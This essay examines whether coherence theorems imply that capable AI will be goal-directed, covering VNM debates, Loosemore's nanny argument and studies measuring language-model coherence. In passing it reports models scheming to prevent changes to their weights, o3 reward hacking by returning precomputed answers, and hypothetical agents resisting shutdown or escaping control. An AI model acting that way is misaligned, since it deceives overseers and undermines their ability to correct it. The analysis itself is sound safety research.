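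A skeptic asked why people and organizations don't become utility maximizers. It seemed to the skeptic that the United States could become one only if one person imposed their will on everybody else. Someone replied that a group isn't a utility maximizer, because its collective preferences may not even be transitive.

Many company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when each member's preferences are consistent. Suppose Alice ranks three plans Z, X, Y, Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. A majority then prefers X to Y, a majority prefers Y to Z, and a majority prefers Z to X. Companies face intense competition and still let boards decide by majority vote, so either these circular preferences rarely do much harm or voting has benefits that make up for it.

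A deeper problem with the claim about self-modification is that an agent with conflicting preferences may not see the change as an improvement. Suppose the agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A makes itself consistent. It has to give up at least one of these preferences, such as the one for C over A. It will then pay to swap C for A, which its old self would consider paying for something worse. Self-modification would help an agent with a clear goal and a few careless habits, but might not help one whose goals conflict.

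Another commenter in the 2022 discussion pointed out that efficiency is relative to resources. An agent may be doing as well as it can with the resources it has, and an inefficient agent with a lot of resources can beat an efficient one with few. Perfect coherence also usually takes more computation than any agent has, as Yudkowsky grants, and an incoherent agent may never meet anyone who could exploit its inconsistent preferences. A swindler would probably find it easier to lie, and satisfying the VNM axioms doesn't protect an agent against lies. An AI might therefore do better to learn about fraud than to remove every inconsistency from its preferences.

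An AI can still fix the inconsistencies that lose it money. If it notices that somebody keeps charging it for the same three swaps, it can refuse the next one. So we should expect some movement toward coherence, mostly where incoherence is harmful and easy to fix, which is about as much as Grace claims.

### Humans, states and language models

In 2025 LessWrong users argued about whether the VNM axioms describe any real agent well. One considered the VNM theorem the best available model of rational agents, and thought that rejecting its implications for AI would be like rejecting a prediction of Newton's theory of gravity because the theory has flaws. A critic answered that we know when Newton's theory works but not when VNM does, and that humans, other animals and language models all routinely depart from VNM. For instance, people often follow moral rules even when breaking one would get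 them more of what they want.

Another critic added states and corporations to the list, and asked why evolution's long optimization of animals hasn't made them more like VNM agents. Part of the answer must be that thinking uses energy, which the theorem doesn't account for. When the defender said that the theory had made many accurate predictions in microeconomics, somebody asked for three examples.

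The critics have the stronger argument about existing agents. But evidence from today's agents can't settle how far more capable agents will behave, and Grace predicts only that agents will become more coherent, not that they will become perfect maximizers. We would need to know whether systems become more coherent as they become more capable, and measurements of language models' preferences are more direct evidence of this than comparisons with Newton.

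An agent might also become more capable without becoming more like a VNM agent. The LessWrong post *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* suggests economies as a possible example, crediting the idea to Scott Garrabrant. Suppose a flood becomes possible. People who fear floods spend money preparing for one, so they have less influence over what the economy produces if no flood comes. The economy's preferences for the no-flood case have then changed merely because a flood was possible, which violates independence. Yet economies get better at producing things over time. The post acknowledges that it has no mathematical account of how an economy would protect itself from thieves and invaders, but it also has none of how a VNM agent would keep new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

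According to the same post, language models that scheme to prevent changes to their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may be approaching what any smart mind would become, or they may be imitating what people have written about AI. If they are imitating, their scheming is weak evidence for the coherence argument, though it is a problem either way.

### Which step fails

The argument fails at the step from avoiding sure losses to having a consistent utility function. If we allow utility functions over whole histories, every agent has one, including the twitching robot, which neither seeks resources nor resists shutdown. So having such a function doesn't show that an AI will do either. If we require a utility function over outcomes, such as the number of paperclips in the world, those behaviors become more plausible. But an agent can avoid sure losses without having a function of that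 kind, because its preferences can be incomplete or violate continuity.

Several arguments for catastrophe don't depend on this step. Bostrom's starts from an agent that already has a final goal. Somebody could also deliberately build an AI with an explicit utility function, like the robot that fills the cauldron.

Steven Byrnes, commenting on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options*, proposed that we stop talking about VNM agents and ask how much an AI cares about the future. An AI that cares about the future has some reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, unless something else it cares about outweighs this. An AI that cares only about future paperclips will, other things equal, make more of them than one that also wants humans to stay in control. But Byrnes thinks an AI can also want things that aren't about the distant future, such as to be helpful or to follow norms, and that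 it could keep wanting them however long it reflected. The coherence theorems don't determine whether an AI will end up with such wants, which depends on how people design and train it.

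## Whether real AI designs keep goals in a separate part

In the 2017 thread under chaosmage's post, TheAncientGeek argued that organisms and neural networks have no separate, reprogrammable utility function, and that any utility function in them could only be an aspect of their functioning "entangled with all the others." In TheAncientGeek's view, a replaceable utility function exists only in symbolic AI, the older style in which programmers write the concepts and rules by hand.

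A hand-written delivery planner, for example, might contain a line of code that scores each route by its length. A programmer who wants the planner to save fuel can rewrite that line and leave the rest of the program alone. A neural network has no such line; training adjusts its weights together, and the same weights may help it both recognize a street and prefer one route to another.

If TheAncientGeek is right, the plan of working out the correct utility function and installing it would fail for such an AI. Nor could programmers install a slightly wrong function that the AI then pursues to the letter. The AI could still be dangerous for other reasons, and its makers would have one less way to repair it.

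The claim is a little too strong. Even in organisms, desires can change while knowledge stays the same. An appetite suppressant makes people want less food without making them forget what food is. Some systems built from neural networks also have a separate part for scoring. For example, DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero uses a network to estimate who is winning and a search procedure to find moves that lead to good estimates.

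Chatbots are a mixed case. Their makers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the chatbot. The reward model is a separate part that engineers can replace, but it belongs to the training process, so replacing it doesn't change a finished chatbot unless someone trains the chatbot again.

### Loosemore's nanny

TheAncientGeek had defended a similar view two years earlier in a debate about Richard Loosemore's work. Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) criticizes a well-known scenario in which an AI with the goal of maximizing human happiness puts everyone on a dopamine drip, even though it is intelligent enough to know that nobody meant this.

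Loosemore thinks such scenarios assume a design built around an expected utility function, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. It stores its knowledge as statements, reasons about them logically, and keeps its goals as statements in a motivation system. He prefers a design called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as possible. Goals work the same way, so no single statement controls everything. If such a system planned a family's holiday, it would reject a cheap trip that everyone would hate, because the trip would violate too many other constraints. He considers people to be swarm relaxation intelligences, so by his count about seven billion already exist.

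Loosemore mainly argues that the nanny contradicts itself. It knows that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong, and that it has to cut its searches short. Its programmers also tell it that the drip results from an error. To go ahead anyway, it has to treat its own conclusion as beyond doubt, which Loosemore calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility. In the longer version he posted on LessWrong in 2015, he adds that an AI that ignored such evidence once would probably have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent.

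A commenter under that version explained why there may be no contradiction. Suppose the programmers try to capture benevolence in a formula called B001, fail, and program the AI to maximize B001. The AI may realize that people mean something else by benevolence and maximize B001 regardless. Loosemore replied that this just repeated the position his paper had refuted. But it can be true both that the programmers meant something else and that a plan maximizes B001. Another commenter suggested that Loosemore had described an AI with an infallible goal, which can doubt all its beliefs but never asks whether its goal is mistaken. Such an AI could still become very capable, because it could learn from its factual errors.

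Loosemore is more convincing about safeguards. Yudkowsky had considered adding code that checks the AI's plans against its programmers' intentions, but worried that an AI meant to maximize their satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asks why the AI wouldn't first check whether they approved. A check before every action would cover the rewiring too, so the disaster depends on a design that puts efficiency above the check. But the check works only if the AI is also designed to describe its plans honestly.

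Loosemore ends by predicting that even a badly designed AI would notice its flaw and turn itself into a swarm relaxation system. This doesn't follow for an AI that maximizes B001, because it has the reason Bostrom gave for keeping its goal from changing.

### The "no true Scotsman" charge

In the 2015 debate, a commenter suggested that Loosemore's argument might commit the "no true Scotsman" fallacy, which protects a claim by redefining a term to exclude counterexamples. On this reading, Loosemore says that no true superintelligence would drug everyone only because he has defined superintelligence as too smart to do so. Loosemore answered that someone who denies that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg isn't redefining "sea slug", because we have independent reasons to think that sea slugs can't bite through bone.

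TheAncientGeek gave a different answer, that an AI of the kind people are likely to build "won't even have the ability to compartmentalise" its goals from its knowledge. A compartmentalized AI keeps its goals separate from what it learns about the world. The nanny needs this design because it has one definition of happiness in its goal system, where learning can't correct it, and a better one in its general knowledge. TheAncientGeek added that it isn't a fallacy to say no competent researcher would build an AI that way. The commenter accepted this and thanked TheAncientGeek for the change of mind.

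TheAncientGeek is right that this isn't a fallacy, but it is a weaker claim than Loosemore's. Loosemore argued that the nanny is incoherent, while TheAncientGeek says only that no competent engineer will build one, a prediction that could turn out to be wrong.

*Learning values versus learning knowledge*, a 2016 LessWrong post, gives a reason to expect a split between goals and knowledge. An AI that only has to understand the words "chocolate bar" benefits from an accurate definition, but if its goal is to make chocolate bars and it has to complete the definition itself, it benefits from one that is easy to satisfy. It might then meet its goal using a concept that counts any collection of more than one atom as a chocolate bar, while keeping a separate concept of real chocolate bars, which it still needs to know about.

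A critic in that thread, making much the same argument as TheAncientGeek, compared this design to a car whose wheels fall off when the driver presses a button. Somebody could build it, but it would take extra work and nobody has a reason to. The critic also objected that the same people who expect an AI to talk its way out of confinement assume it can't understand a spoken instruction.

The post's author replied that an AI able to understand its instructions still might not use that ability. Something would have to make it honestly do what the words mean, and the author said nobody had suggested how. The critic thought this problem existed only for designers who start with a separate utility function. The author disagreed, arguing that programmers have to write an AI's goals before it understands language.

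### Knowing what people want without caring

This is also the most common reply to Loosemore. Understanding a wish doesn't make an AI care about it. A superintelligence might know its makers' values better than they do, but it would still act on the goal they gave its much simpler first version. They can't ask the superintelligence how to write that goal, because they have to write it before the superintelligence exists.

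Another commenter asked what is logically wrong with getting strawberries off a plant by burning them. An AI may know that people want to eat the strawberries, but that is only a fact about people and doesn't give the AI a reason to keep the strawberries intact. If every departure from normal practice counted as a contradiction, an AI might refuse to help cure aging because living forever contradicts everything it knows about death.

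A defender of Loosemore answered that the nanny's contradiction is between two parts of the AI, a fixed definition of happiness and what the AI has learned about happiness. The designers could make the AI switch to a safe mode whenever it found such a conflict. That would be a useful precaution, but the AI would switch modes only if somebody had built it to do so, which is the point of the strawberry example.

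Large language models have since reversed the order assumed in the 2016 post. Developers first train them on huge amounts of text, from which they learn what words like "happiness" mean, and only then train them to follow instructions. Users make requests in ordinary language, and the same network both interprets the words and acts on them. It contains no programmer's definition of happiness that training can't change. So TheAncientGeek's prediction about design was largely right. Loosemore was also partly right, because these networks don't store knowledge as neat logical statements, though they don't work by swarm relaxation either.

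But models did turn out to understand requests without always obeying them. After the first stage of training, a model may respond to a question by writing more questions, as if it were continuing an exam paper. The second stage trains it to use its knowledge to do what people ask, but doesn't fully succeed. METR, an organization that tests AI models, described examples of this failure in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one, OpenAI's model o3 was told to write a fast program, but it found the answer that the scoring software had already computed and returned that. When METR asked about such tricks, the models correctly answered that users didn't want them.

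This is a small-scale version of the nanny example. The model interpreted the instruction correctly but did something else, even though nobody had separated its goals from its knowledge. Avoiding that separation is therefore not enough to make an AI act on its understanding.

### How training on outcomes can produce goals

Training may also produce goal-directed AI, and this argument does not rely on the VNM axioms. But training a neural network to minimize a loss, a number that measures its errors, does not necessarily make it a utility maximizer, as one version of the argument claims. The training process minimizes the loss by adjusting the network's weights, and the finished network may not contain the loss function or try to minimize anything. Similarly, evolution favored people who had more children, but many people use contraception. The loss function is built into the training process,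 but for the network it is at most an as-if utility function.

A better version starts from what long tasks require. Suppose a company trains an agent to repair software and rewards it only when the repaired program passes its tests. A few memorized tricks may be enough for a small repair, but for one that takes several days, the agent has to notice when a step has failed, look for another way, and keep going until the program works. Training strengthens whatever inside the network does this. The resulting agent is goal-directed in the sense that it reliably brings about a certain outcome across many circumstances, and nobody has to threaten it with a money pump or write a utility function to make it so.

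It is less clear how widely such an agent would pursue its goals. In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant suggests that a model could learn to combine humanlike habits effectively. It would be good at pursuing goals within a certain domain, but it wouldn't think to get control of more computer chips if that wasn't in its training data. The participants disagree about how natural it would be for an AI to have a general reasoning process that uses everything it knows.

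If the habits theory is right, an agent that repairs software could be very persistent and still never try to acquire power. But this protection shrinks as companies train agents on more kinds of work. An agent trained to run a business, for example, would have plenty of practice at acquiring resources.

Commercial pressure also matters for TheAncientGeek's argument about likely designs. In a 2022 discussion, one commenter argued that even if the first general AIs don't try hard to optimize anything, somebody will eventually build one that does, perhaps to raise a company's stock price. This is plausible, since companies already want agents that can finish long tasks unsupervised. But such an agent might not have a separate utility function, so its builders might have no single part to fix if it went wrong.

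If so, safety has to come from something other than a perfect utility function. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes building AI systems that follow instructions in safe ways, rather than systems whose long-term goals we would be happy to see optimized extremely hard. Safety then depends mostly on whether an AI rejects options such as escaping human control, and its other motivations can be somewhat wrong without causing a disaster. This plan suits neural networks better, because engineers can test for unsafe behavior and train against it without finding a separate goal in the network. But as in TheAncientGeek's kettle example, passing tests in ordinary conditions doesn't show what a system will do in unusual ones.

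### Measuring the coherence of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, and looked for utilities that would explain the answers. Utilities explained the answers of more capable models better. In the largest models, circular preferences made up less than 1% of the cases tested. These results support Grace's prediction that agents will become more coherent, at least in their answers to short questions.

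Some of the coherence that the test finds comes from its design. A model that has to choose between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album can't easily show that it has no preference between them, which is the possibility that matters most to Thornley's argument. The format of the questions matters too. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that leading models' cultural preferences were highly unstable when the presentation of the questions changed.

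Utilities fitted to answers are as-if utility functions, but Mazeika and colleagues also looked inside the models and found that a simple formula could estimate the utilities from a network's internal activity. The formula worked better in larger models. Of all this evidence, that finding comes closest to showing a built-in utility function. But a network can contain information about its preferences that doesn't cause its choices, just as a car's speedometer shows its speed without driving the wheels. To show that the utilities were built in, researchers would have to change that internal activity and see the model's choices change to match.

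The same researchers trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including on new questions. This complicates TheAncientGeek's claim that nobody can separate out and reprogram a network's utility function, because the researchers partly reprogrammed the model's preferences without separating them out. But such training can change weights throughout the network, so it is less precise than rewriting one line of a delivery planner.

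In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes instead of preferences, asking whether AI models fail consistently, as they would if they were pursuing the wrong goal, or erratically. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 10. A model that answers 13 every time has a consistent error, called bias. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so its error is all variance. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

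In every task and leading model they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. Size had no consistent effect, but in several experiments larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. This counts against the idea that greater capability will by itself turn AI systems into consistent maximizers. The results are compatible with *Utility Engineering*, because a model can answer short questions consistently and still act incoherently in a long task.

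These results also concern only as-if utility functions. A model may make a consistent error because it learned a wrong fact, rather than because it has a goal. Erratic behavior also doesn't rule out a dangerous goal. An agent that tried to disable its off switch in one run out of twenty would look inconsistent, but one attempt might be enough to prevent a shutdown.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. The networks only approximated a maximizer, even though they were trained to act like one. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for faster than they learned to reach it reliably.
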